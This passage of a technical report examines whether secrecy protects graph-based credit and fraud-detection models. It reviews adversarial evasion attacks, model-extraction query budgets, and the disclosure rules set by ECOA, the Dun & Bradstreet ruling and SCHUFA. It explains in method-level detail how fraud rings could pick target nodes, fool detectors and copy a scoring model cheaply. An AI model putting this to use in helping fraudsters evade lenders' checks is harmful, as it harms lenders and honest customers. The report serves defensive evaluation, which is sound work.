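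Choosing a detector that is hard to attack protected an insurer more than hiding which detector it used. When both the victim and the surrogate were plain GCNs, the share of missed insurance frauds rose about 72 points, from 27.7% to 99.5%. When both were CARE-GNN, it rose 10 points. Switching from the GCN to CARE-GNN therefore avoided about 61 points of the increase, and keeping the choice secret avoided another eight.

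These figures don't account for how hard the attack would be to carry out. On the insurance data, the attack added an average of about 19 claims and 130 links, while the gangs in the test set had between five and six fraudulent claims each. Every added claim needs a policyholder and paperwork, and an investigator might reject it. However, the insurer would be unlikely to notice the attack in its overall statistics, because the error rate on everybody else's claims stayed at about half a per cent.

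### Why an attack on one model works on another

Attacks transfer from one GNN to another because GNNs all combine a node's data with its neighbours' data, even when their designs and parameters differ. Like the applicant in the worked score, a gang that surrounds its accounts with safe-looking nodes relies on this and doesn't need to know the exact weights.

An attacker doesn't always need a surrogate to choose the features of injected nodes. When Choi and colleagues gave the injected news articles the features of randomly chosen real articles, and used their method only to choose the links, CARE-GNN missed 78% of the gang's nodes, compared with 89% when they designed the features too and 48% with no attack. Copying features was much less effective against GAGA, which missed 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack and 22% with no attack.

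Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, worked out how much an attacker can learn from the graph alone. They asked which nodes' data an attacker should alter to do the most damage to a GCN's decisions overall. With $L$ rounds of message passing, the expected damage from altering node $i$ is approximately

$$\delta_i = C \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[ M^L \right]_{ji}$$

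The sum is the number of random walkers expected to finish at node $i$ if one starts at each of the $N$ nodes and takes $L$ steps. At each step, a walker either stays put or moves to a neighbour, with equal chances for each option. $M$ is the table of chances for one step. The sum resembles PageRank, the measure that Google used to rank web pages.

Suppose a seller is linked to three buyers who have no other links, and the model has one round. The seller's walker can stay or move to any of the three buyers, so it stays with a chance of 1/4. Each buyer's walker moves to the seller with a chance of 1/2. The seller's total is 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75. Each buyer's total is 1/4 from the seller's walker plus 1/2 from their own, or 0.75. Altering the seller's data should therefore do more than twice as much damage as altering one buyer's.

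The model's parameters appear only in $C$, which is the same for every node, so an attacker can rank the nodes without knowing the parameters. This result holds on average, for small changes, and depends on simplifying assumptions, including that every node has the same chance of belonging to each class. The formula identifies which node to alter, but the attacker also needs to know which of its features to change and in which direction. In credit, people can often guess the direction, since a higher income rarely counts against an applicant. It is much harder to guess for a fraud model with hundreds of calculated features.

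Ma and colleagues tested an attack that doesn't require knowing the model on three citation graphs, altering 1% of the nodes. They excluded the best-connected 10%, which represent accounts a fraudster can't take over, such as a celebrity's. They ranked the remaining nodes to decide which to alter, and had to adjust the ranking to avoid choosing nodes that affect the same neighbours. On the Cora graph, the attack reduced a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.5% and a seven-layer network's from 86.2% to 52.7%. It worked even though they based the ranking on four rounds of message passing, which was wrong for both models. Against the two-layer GCN on Cora, choosing the allowed nodes with the most links did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 78.2%.

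The model wasn't completely hidden in this test, because the researchers used its gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which features to change. The gradients were a substitute for a specialist's knowledge. The results support the claim that an attacker can choose which nodes to attack without access to the model, but not the stronger claim that an attacker needs no information from it.

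### When hiding the architecture matters

In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested a much more limited attacker, who could add only one node with one link and didn't know the victim model's type, parameters or answers. They planned the attack on a GCN, then used it against GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which passes information over longer distances. They used data on Reddit posts, Amazon products and academic papers, but no financial data.

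| Data | Victim | Wrong before the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | GAT | 8.5% | 94.6% |
| Reddit posts | APPNP | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| Amazon products | GAT | 24.3% | 95.0% |
| Amazon products | APPNP | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Academic papers | GAT | 21.1% | 36.5% |
| Academic papers | APPNP | 19.9% | 28.9% |

Hiding the architecture was useless on the posts and products, because a better-informed attacker could have gained almost nothing more. The attack was much weaker on the papers. Tao and colleagues point to the features. Posts and products have continuous features, which can take any value within a range, while a paper has a list of keywords that are either present or absent, and the attacker could include only as many as an average paper has. Choi and colleagues make the same point about their insurance data, where the features are also discrete and most of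 the attacks were weaker.

Discrete features might also explain why hiding the architecture helped more on the insurance data than on the news data. An attacker who can set features to any value can change a case so much that every model misclassifies it, so small differences between the surrogate and the victim stop mattering. If the attacker can only switch a few features on or off, the altered case may barely fool the surrogate, and a slightly different victim will still classify it correctly. The Yelp data don't fit this explanation neatly, because hiding the architecture clearly protected GAGA there even though the features are continuous. If the explanation is broadly right, secrecy helps most when a lender already restricts what an applicant can change, for example by checking income against payroll records.

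The success rates on posts and products also overstate the danger to a lender. Those models had 41 and 35 classes, and any wrong class counted as a success. A lender's model has only two classes, and a fraudster needs it to make one particular mistake. The invented posts and products could also combine feature values in ways that no real one does, but a real account has to belong to somebody and behave plausibly.

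### Hiding the graph

The attacker had the graph in all of these experiments. Ma and colleagues describe attackers with "access to only a subset of nodes", but this refers to which nodes an attacker may alter. The attacker still needs every link in the graph to calculate the random walks. These studies therefore provide only indirect evidence on whether hiding the graph protects more than hiding the model.

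An attacker who can't see the graph has little basis for choosing between nodes, and might do about as well as one who chooses at random. In the main tests by Ma and colleagues, random choice did between 38% and 61% as much damage as their method. If random choice is a fair substitute for an attack without the graph, hiding the graph would prevent roughly half the damage.

The transaction graph results support the same conclusion. In the test on 800 new cases, an attacker who could see the graph but not query the model about those cases caused about 22 of the 24 possible errors, while random deletion caused nine. Some of that 13-error difference came from knowledge of the model rather than the graph, because the attacking program had learned from the model's decisions on earlier cases. Even so, this is the best available sign from financial data that hiding the graph protects more than hiding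 the model.

Limiting which nodes an attacker can control also reduces the damage, regardless of what the attacker can see. When Ma and colleagues put the best-connected 30% of nodes off limits instead of 10%, the damage to the seven-layer network on Cora fell from 33.5 points to 27.1. For the two-layer GCN on Pubmed, a graph of medical papers, it fell from 8.4 points to 5.4. A lender gets the same benefit by protecting its best-connected customers' accounts against takeover.

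A fraud ring also knows more of a hidden graph than a stranger does. To attack a GNN with two rounds of message passing, the ring needs to know only the part of the graph within two links of its own accounts. Choi and colleagues' attack considered at most 128 existing nodes for each gang, all within two links of the gang's own, but it used the complete graph to train the surrogate. A ring would know many of its accounts' links to honest customers, but usually not whom those customers deal with. How well the attack would work with only that knowledge has not been established. A lender could find out by repeating the experiment on its own data after removing the parts of the graph a ring would not know.

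### Hiding the training labels

Past outcomes, such as who repaid and which claims were fraudulent, are also secret, but these attackers mostly had them. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) provides some evidence of how much knowing them helps an attacker, although only for poisoning attacks on citation graphs. The researchers examined Mettack, an attack that uses the training labels and changes links before the model trains. When the number of links it changed equaled 20% of those in the Cora graph, a GCN's accuracy fell to 55.9%. When the researchers trained the GCN on a different tenth of the papers, its accuracy under the same attack was 80.5%.

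Mettack makes most of its changes close to the papers the attacker expects the model to learn from, so much of the effort is wasted if the model learns from others. If a lender drew a new random sample of past customers each time it retrained, that sample would be a secret it could replace, and so closer to Kerckhoffs's changeable key than the model's other secrets are.

An attacker can respond by spreading the changes evenly. Zhan and Pei built an attack that does this without labels or queries, by grouping similar nodes and treating the groups as the true classes. On Cora, the GCN misclassified 23.9% of papers under this attack, compared with 21.3% when the same number of links were added at random. On two other citation graphs, the attack beat random changes by 2.2 and 5.5 percentage points. The attacker in these tests could see every link and feature, so seeing the graph isn't always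 enough to do much better than random changes.

The two attacks had different limits on which links they could change, so the difference in their results isn't an exact measure of how much the labels helped. Both also required changing far more of the graph than any outsider could. For an evasion attack, an attacker without labels would have to train the surrogate on the victim model's outputs.

### Fraud models that don't use a graph

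Most fraud models in use work on tables of transactions, and the same question arises for them. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used a public set of 284,807 card payments made by European customers over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It caught 92% of the frauds in the test data. They then altered the frauds using the fast gradient sign method:

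$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J\right)$$

Here $x$ is the transaction and $J$ is the model's error. The method shifts every feature by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error. With $\epsilon$ set at 2.2, the model caught 56% of the frauds in the test data, or about 55 of roughly 98, down from about 90.

Although this was a white-box attack, it needed only the signs of the model's 30 feature weights. In a logistic regression, the direction of each shift depends only on the sign of that feature's weight, so an attacker could have made the same changes without knowing the weights' sizes. Hiding the exact weights gives little protection when their signs are easy to guess.

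In this dataset, however, the signs would be hard to guess. To protect confidentiality, the data's owners combined the details of each payment into 28 unnamed numbers, leaving only the time and amount unchanged. The attack shifted all of these numbers freely. A real fraudster chooses a shop, a time and an amount, and would need the owners' secret formula to know how those choices affect the 28 numbers. Some combinations of shifts may not correspond to any possible purchase. Keeping the formula secret would have protected this model best, but the experiment didn't require the attacker to know it.

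Fok and colleagues also report that raising $\epsilon$ above 2.2 did no further damage, and suggest that the method has a maximum effect. That is doubtful for a logistic regression, because a larger shift in the same direction should always lower its fraud score, so the model should have caught fewer and fewer frauds. The damage more likely levelled off because of how the attack software ran. For instance, the gradients for the most obvious frauds may have been so small that the computer rounded them to zero. As with the gradient attack on the transaction graph, the white-box result probably understates what a fully informed attacker could do.

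To test transfer, they submitted the altered frauds to a random forest, which decides by a vote among many decision trees and works very differently from a logistic regression. They conclude that the attack remained effective. However, they measured the share of altered frauds that the forest got wrong without subtracting those it would have missed anyway, so the result can overstate the attack's effect. Both models were also trained on the same data, so the test is better evidence about hiding the type of model than about hiding its training data.

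Banks can run comparisons like these on their own systems. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proposes using black-box attacks to evaluate the security of card-fraud models. Results from a working system may be quite different from those on a public dataset, because a working system can send doubtful transactions to a human reviewer, as in the live test by Cartella and colleagues.

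## Estimating how many queries it takes to copy the model

An attacker with no record of past outcomes can instead train a copy on the victim model's answers. How well secrecy protects the model depends on how many answers it takes to train a useful copy, and on how easily each kind of attacker can collect them. Extraction experiments have used from 10 to more than 16,000 answers. Almost all of these experiments used stand-ins for financial data, mainly graphs of academic papers, shop products and online posts.

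### How extraction works

The attacker picks cases, such as its own customers, queries the victim model about them, and trains a surrogate on the answers. Measuring the surrogate's fidelity takes more answers, on cases not used in training. Researchers can get these without using up a query budget because they run both models. A real attacker has to use part of its query budget on them, or use the copy without knowing its fidelity.

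For the simplest models, algebra gives the number of queries. A logistic regression with $d$ features turns a case into a probability $p$ through

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

An attacker who chooses the features $x$ and sees $p$ gets one equation per query. The model has $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant $b$, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries reveal all of it. A card-fraud model with 30 features, like the one Fok and colleagues attacked, takes 31 queries to copy. Recovering the weights from hard labels takes many more.

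A GNN has too many weights to solve for this way. Even a small one that sorts papers in the Cora citation graph into seven classes has about 23,000 weights if it reduces each paper's 1,433 keyword inputs to 16 numbers. An attacker therefore copies a GNN by imitating its decisions without recovering its weights.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that extraction worked against commercial prediction platforms. One of the models they copied used German credit data. This is the closest of these early results to lending, but the model used a table of applicants rather than a graph, and it was not a lender's working system.

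DeFazio and Ramesh (2019) applied the idea to GNNs in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*. They made small changes to the neighbourhoods of known nodes, queried the victim model with the altered versions and reported fidelity of up to about 80%. Their attacker could see everything within two links of each node and knew how common each class was. In *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested attackers who lacked some of the features or links, or who had only a separate graph of the same kind. These attackers reached 79% to 90% fidelity by querying about a quarter of the papers in Cora.

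### Twelve attacks on ten graphs

These early figures are hard to compare because each team used its own data, budgets and assumptions. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve attacks under the same conditions on ten graphs, with five main query budgets, and repeated each test three times. It also tested defences, including by attacking defended models.

Each budget is a fraction of the test set, so the same budget means more queries on a larger graph. On Cora, where the standard test set has 1,000 papers, the five budgets come to roughly 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 queries. The table shows the fidelity of four attacks on Cora. *CEGA* (2025) chooses nodes that are well connected, different from each other and hard for its current surrogate to classify. The data-free attack, a version of one by Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024), generates its own graphs to send as queries.

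| Attack on Cora | About 50 queries | About 100 | About 250 | About 500 | About 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, one of six versions | 75.8% | 82.1% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| CEGA | 78.4% | 86.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Data-free, with hard labels | 79.9% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 67.6% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 69.0% | 68.2% |

The three stronger attacks get most of their performance from the first 250 queries, and the next 750 add between two and eight points. A query limit that cuts an attacker from 1,000 answers to 500 would therefore barely affect the copy. The attack by DeFazio and Ramesh doesn't improve with more queries, so its method of choosing them must be limiting it.

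Zhao and colleagues conclude that at medium budgets the strongest attacks exceed 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs. Computing power is no obstacle, since most of the attacks took a few minutes or less on a single graphics processor. One attack that reconstructs missing links took longer, from 1.5 to 16 hours on the seven graphs for which they list times.

One exception is Computers, a graph of Amazon products that customers buy together. Even with the largest budget, the best attack there reached only 84% fidelity. Some results also varied widely between runs. One attack averaged 67% over three runs with a standard deviation of 45 points, so the copy was almost perfect in some runs and almost useless in others. The weak copies probably reflect a badly trained victim at least as much as a graph that is hard to copy. The victim's own accuracy averaged 44.6%, with a standard deviation of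 22.4 points. A larger GNN on the same graph scored a steady 75.2%, and the four victims that Song and colleagues trained on it all scored about 89% or 90%.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that heterophilic graphs are harder to copy. This would matter for fraud detection, where fraudsters often link themselves to honest customers. However, they base this conclusion on two graphs, and only one of them supports it. The table compares both with Cora and OGBN-Arxiv, a large citation graph.

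| Graph | Links that join the same class | Classes | Best fidelity at the middle budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| RomanEmpire (words in an encyclopaedia article) | 29% | 18 | About 81% |
| AmazonRatings (products by customer rating) | 45% | 5 | About 95% |
| OGBN-Arxiv (academic papers) | 70% | 40 | About 82% |
| Cora (academic papers) | 81% | 7 | About 92% |

The number of classes fits these results better than homophily does. AmazonRatings was the easiest of the four to copy despite having little homophily, and OGBN-Arxiv was almost as hard as RomanEmpire despite having a lot. A copy has more ways to disagree with a victim model that chooses between 40 classes. Zhao and colleagues suggest a different reason for the AmazonRatings result, which is that neighbouring products tend to have similar ratings even when they aren't identical. Four graphs are too few to tell which explanation is right.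 But a fraud model usually has two classes, so a vendor shouldn't expect heterophily alone to protect it.

A vendor also shouldn't rely on hiding the architecture. Zhao and colleagues found that a mismatch between the victim's architecture and the surrogate's lowers fidelity without preventing extraction. The attacker doesn't need to match the victim's size either. When Song and colleagues varied the depth and width of their surrogate on Cora, the results changed by only about one to four percentage points.

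### Copying a model with 100 answers

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied how well an attacker could copy a GNN with very few queries and only hard labels. They split the GNN into an encoder, which turns each node's features and neighbourhood into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a decision. Earlier attacks used queries to copy both parts, whereas this one gets an encoder without querying the victim model and uses all its queries to copy the head.

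The hypothetical lender from the worked score shows why this is possible. Someone who has guessed the form of the lender's formula and holds data on a group of customers can calculate each customer's own value and the mean of their neighbours' values without querying the model. They need queries only to narrow down the weights and the cut-off.

A GNN's encoder does something similar with many more numbers, and it needs little training to be useful. If an attacker builds an encoder with random parameters, it still combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, because message passing does that whatever the parameters are. Two nodes with identical features and identical neighbourhoods get identical descriptions, and similar nodes usually get similar ones. The random parameters scramble what each number in a description means, but the head can still learn to use these descriptions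 as long as different kinds of node get different ones.

Podhajski and colleagues cite earlier studies that support this. On a graph of Reddit posts, a trained head on top of a random encoder was 93.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% when the encoder was also trained. The shortcut worked less well when researchers trained and tested on one small graph, such as Cora, where accuracy was 69.3% with a random encoder and 82.3% with a trained one. For such graphs, the attacker trains the encoder on its own data by self-supervised learning, which uses patterns in the data as the training signal instead of labels, so this step still takes no queries.

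The attacker then uses the encoder's descriptions to sort its nodes into groups of similar nodes, one group per query, and asks about the most typical node in each group. This avoids wasting queries on near-duplicates. The table shows the fidelity after 100 queries when the victim (GraphSAGE) and the surrogate (GCN) have different architectures. Ordinary training means training the whole surrogate on the answers to randomly chosen queries.

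| Data | Ordinary training | Random encoder, random queries | Random encoder, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 47.0% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Computer science authors | 74.5% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| Physics authors | 91.1% | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| Amazon photo products | 83.3% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Wikipedia articles | 71.0% | 71.4% | 73.6% |

The best-known result is for the graph of physics authors, where the copy reached 91% accuracy with 100 queries. Podhajski and colleagues compare this with the best earlier method, which needed about 5,000 queries and the victim model's internal descriptions of the nodes. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because their own tests show that ordinary training with the same 100 answers already gives 89.9% accuracy, little more than one point below the new method. The physics graph is easy to copy. The new method helped substantially on Reddit,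 where it raised fidelity from 47.0% to 82.7%.

With only ten queries, the locally trained encoder also helped a lot. On Cora, one type of surrogate reached 57.7% accuracy with the encoder, compared with 39.1% for ordinary training and 83.3% for the victim. That is a poor copy, but ten queries is very few for a problem with seven classes.

The figure of 100 includes only the model's answers. The attacker also needs features and links for a much larger group of nodes to sort and choose from, drawn from the same source as the victim's data. In these tests, the attacker's nodes and the victim's data came from the same dataset. A client firm may have enough of this data, except for the links, but a loan applicant doesn't.

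The random encoder may also work less well on fraud, though none of these experiments tested this. A paper's keywords and citations indicate its subject, so even an untrained encoder gives papers on the same subject similar descriptions. If fraudsters succeed in looking like honest customers, the encoder may give the two groups similar descriptions too, and a handful of labels won't separate them.

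### Copying a model without the full graph

Song and colleagues found that the published code for several attacks gave the attacker the whole graph, and that this made the attacks look stronger. The code ran the victim model on the complete graph and returned only the answers for the chosen nodes, so each answer reflected links that the attacker was not supposed to have.

Song and colleagues allowed their own attacker to send only the links between nodes it held, which makes a large difference. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours. If the attacker holds a random 5% of the papers, the chance that it holds none of those four is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. Most of its queries therefore contain a paper and no links. The victim was trained on a full graph, so its answers about these isolated papers are less accurate, and the surrogate then trains on those answers.

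Attacks that had looked strong did badly under these conditions. When the victim was a GCN on Cora, CEGA reached 28.4% fidelity with 133 queries, compared with 86.5% for about 100 queries in GraphIP-Bench. The attack by DeFazio and Ramesh reached 42.2% with 315 queries. CEGA did barely better than a surrogate trained on answers about a randomly generated graph, which scored 27.3% by putting every paper in the same class.

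Removing the extra links explains only part of that drop. Song and colleagues also gave CEGA hard labels instead of the probabilities it was designed for, and they trained their victim models on a much larger share of the papers. They were also promoting their own attack, so they had less reason to make rival attacks perform well.

Their attack, Dagger, copes with missing links by putting less weight on them. It first describes each node from its own features alone, which works even for a node without neighbours. It then spreads these descriptions along whatever links it has:

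$$H^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}\,H^{(k-1)} + \alpha H^{(0)}$$

Here $H^{(0)}$ holds the original descriptions, $\hat{A}$ is the table of links, and $\alpha$ is the share of the original description that a node keeps at each step. In these tests, $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.3. To make up for having few answers, Dagger also blends pairs of nodes that received different answers and trains on the mixtures. A mixture that is 30% one node and 70% another gets a label split in the same proportions. Finally, Dagger retrains the head so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

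The table shows the results for victims with four different architectures, none of which the attacker knew.

| Graph | Queries | Dagger's fidelity across the four victims |
|---|---|---|
| Cora (academic papers) | 135 | 74% to 76% |
| Computers (Amazon products) | 687 | 73% to 89% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 985 | 92% to 94% |
| Physics (authors) | 1,724 | 95% to 98% |

So the leaked links had made some attacks look far stronger than they were, but copying was still possible without them. On PubMed and Physics, the two larger graphs with few classes, an attacker with hard labels and 5% of the nodes still got a very close copy. Even 1% of the nodes, roughly 200 on PubMed and 345 on Physics, gave competitive results. Going from 1% to 5% helped much more on Cora and Computers.

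Extra queries again improved a copy little once it was good. On Physics, the attack by Wu and colleagues used 16,072 queries to reach 97.6% fidelity against a GCN, while Dagger reached 97.2% with 1,724. Song and colleagues emphasise a case against one victim on Computers, where Dagger used about a twelfth as many queries as Wu's attack and still did 18 points better. This was the most favourable comparison in their results.

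Their discovery also casts doubt on one finding in GraphIP-Bench. When Zhao and colleagues tested attackers who had neither real features nor real links, CEGA's average fidelity fell only from 83.1% to 82.1%. They attribute this to CEGA's ability to learn to choose queries on invented graphs. But Song and colleagues describe CEGA as needing the structure of the whole graph to choose its queries. Song and colleagues also had to give the data-free attack real data, because the original version ended up giving the same answer every time. They do not say that GraphIP-Bench leaks the graph, but a vendor should check what the benchmark's code sends to the victim before relying on its data-free results.

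Dagger's conditions don't match a service where the client sends only an identifier and the vendor looks up the links. Every answer from such a service reflects the full graph, as in the older code. The client gets more accurate answers than Dagger did, but has to train its surrogate to reproduce them from the customer's own details. None of these studies tested that combination, which is probably the most common one in credit scoring.

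### When high fidelity means little

Fidelity can be misleading when a model flags few people. If a fraud model flags 2% of applicants, a surrogate that flags nobody agrees with it about the other 98%, so it has 98% fidelity but is useless. Similarly, about 1% of claims are fraudulent in the insurance data that Choi and colleagues used, so a model that passed every claim would be right about 99% of the time.

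A better test is recall on flagged cases, which is the share of the victim's flagged applicants whom the surrogate also flags. A surrogate that flags everyone has perfect recall, so the test also needs precision, which is the share of the surrogate's flagged applicants whom the victim also flags. The table compares three hypothetical surrogates on 10,000 applicants, of whom the victim flags 200.

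| Surrogate | Fidelity | Recall on flagged cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 98.0% | 0% | None, as it makes no flags |
| Flags 150 of the 200, and 150 others | 98.0% | 75% | 50% |
| Flags 190 of the 200, and 400 others | 95.9% | 95% | 32% |

The first two have the same fidelity, although only the second has learned anything. The third has the lowest fidelity but might be the most useful to a fraudster, because the victim is very unlikely to flag an application that the third one passes.

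An attacker also needs more queries when flags are rare. If it picks 100 applicants at random and the victim flags 2% of people, it can expect two flagged cases and has a 13% chance of seeing none. To see 50, it would need about 2,500 queries. It can reduce that number by asking about people who are likely to be flagged. A client firm, for example, knows which of its past customers turned out to be fraudsters. If the victim flags half of them, 100 queries about these customers will produce about 50 flags. Query counts from academic graphs, where most classes are reasonably common, are therefore too low for a fraud model if the attacker picks people at random, but may be roughly right if it picks people who are likely to be flagged.

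Song and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. On Computers, one of their victims gave its most common answer about 70 times as often as its rarest. (For a model that flags 2% of people, the ratio is 49 to 1.) Dagger's fidelity against that victim was 72.8%, its lowest on any graph. Its macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights all classes equally, was only 50.2%. Removing the step that makes rare answers count as much as common ones lowered fidelity by about five points but macro F1 by 15, so anyone looking only at fidelity would have missed most of the damage. On Cora, one victim never gave one of the seven possible answers to any of the attacker's 135 queries, so no method could have copied that class.

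Overall agreement also doesn't show how a copy behaves near the cut-off, where an applicant has the most to gain from small changes. Song and colleagues separately tested borderline nodes, where the victim's two most likely answers were less than 20 percentage points apart. Dagger agreed with the victim on only 31% to 62% of these. On Physics, where overall fidelity was between 95% and 98%, agreement on borderline nodes was between 52% and 59%. A fraudster could use such a copy to identify which applications are safe or hopeless, but not to predict reliably whether a doubtful one will pass. That may still be enough for an attack that makes large changes, since the gang that Choi and colleagues simulated succeeded with a surrogate that was barely better than guessing at catching fraud.

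A credit model could take fewer queries to copy than a fraud model of the same design, because lenders refuse many more people than fraud models flag. In the approval test for DefaultGNN, the combined score approved 58.5% of corporate firms, so 100 random queries would produce about 40 refusals. A surrogate that approved every firm would have had a fidelity of only 58.5%, so high fidelity in this test does mean that the surrogate has learned something.

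A vendor can measure how many queries it takes to copy its own model. It can train a surrogate on the answers to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of one client's past queries, using only the fields and links that client would have, and plot the surrogate's recall and precision on flagged cases against the number of answers. Unlike any published figure, the result would apply to that vendor's own data.

### What each answer costs

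The cost per answer varies far more among attackers than the number of answers needed varies among attacks. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a vendor charges a client firm one cent per score. The 100 answers that Podhajski and colleagues used would cost $1, the 1,724 that Dagger used on Physics about $17, and the 16,072 for Wu's attack about $161. At a dollar per score, the largest of these would still cost about $16,000, which a company that wanted a rival product could easily afford.

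Even these prices overstate what most clients would have to spend on queries. A lender that checks 500 applicants a day collects 2,500 answers in five working days, all paid for as part of its normal business, and it can train a surrogate on them without sending extra queries. It would still need data and staff for the rest of the work, and it would risk the vendor finding out that it had broken its contract.

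A fraud ring that wants 100 answers from a lender's internal service has to submit 100 applications, each under a separate identity. If a convincing identity cost $50 to create and maintain, again an invented figure, the ring would spend $5,000 on the 100 answers that cost the client $1, and $250,000 on 5,000 answers. A bigger problem for the ring is that a lender that links the applications, for example through a shared device, can refuse them all. Those refusals would also spoil the ring's data, because they would reflect the link between the applications and not the features the ring was trying to test.

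A single applicant can't realistically collect 100 answers, but a loan broker can do so without inventing applicants. The main obstacle for both brokers and client firms is the lender's graph, and the number of queries needed offers very little protection.

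## Checking what decision reasons and explanations give away

Lenders can't keep everything secret, because in the US and the EU they usually have to tell people why they refused them credit. An attacker can learn more about the model from a reason than from a bare refusal. How much more depends on the form of the reason, and lenders have some choice about that under the law.

### What US lenders must disclose

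Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them. The Act covers both consumer and business credit, according to the consumer-law centre NCLC. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give its principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed its internal standards.

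The lender can still keep its formula, weights and cut-off secret. Under the regulation's official commentary, it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. But it must give the reasons it actually used. If it refused an applicant because of their links to defaulting customers, it must find a truthful way to say so, and the applicant then knows that the lender scores links.

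The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised changes to Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. None of the three principal changes concerns the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. The bureau removed the provisions that made lenders liable for neutral-looking practices with discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes run for profit. A law firm's summary, Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), lists these as the principal changes, and the abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) names the same three subjects.

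In 2022, the bureau also took the view, in guidance on complex models, that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complicated to explain. The bureau can withdraw guidance far more easily than it can change a regulation, so a lender should check whether this guidance is still in force. Even if it has been withdrawn, the lender must still give specific reasons, because the regulation has no exception for complicated models.

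### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that people get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the vendor's client "draws strongly" on it, so the vendor can't avoid this duty by arguing that the client made the final decision.

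In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the vendor of an automated credit assessment must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given CK a score, which showed very good credit standing despite the refusal, and said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting".

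The firm lost in 2019, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the firm had already disclosed enough. CK challenged this, and the Viennese court hearing her case appointed an expert. The expert thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores that the firm had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check the formula. Anyone with all of this would have had the whole model and a set of real scores to test it against.

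The Court of Justice required less. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard, because most people couldn't understand either. CK had to be able to tell which of her data the firm had used, however complex the calculation. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

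A firm that wants to protect its model doesn't routinely have to give applicants the model's parameters, but the kind of explanation the Court suggested reveals where the model's decision changes.

The Court also ruled that a firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. That body then balances the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this.

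The part about other people's data matters especially for graph-based models. If CK's score had depended on defaults by people she had sent money to, a full explanation would have revealed their debts to her. The Court did not consider the argument that an explanation would help people cheat. A lender making this argument would probably need evidence, because the GDPR allows limits on the right only where they are necessary and proportionate.

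### SCHUFA's published score

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. It used to defend keeping its scoring formula secret but has since published one. In 2022, it explained which factors affected its score but withheld the exact formula, officially to prevent manipulation, according to the German technology site Basic Thinking (2022). SCHUFA later added an online simulator that was supposed to explain the most important factors in seven steps.

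In March 2026, SCHUFA replaced that score with one that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). According to SCHUFA, each of twelve criteria earns points, and the total lies between 100 and 999. The old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* Consumers and companies now see the same score. Before the change, consumers received a basic score that was different from the one companies saw, according to the trade association BIIA.

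SCHUFA's change of policy shows that a large bureau can publish its scoring rule and still find lenders willing to use the score. It doesn't yet show that publication is safe, because the new score became public only in March 2026 and many loans take longer than a few months to go bad. SCHUFA also changed the score when it published the rule, so nobody can compare the same score before and after publication.

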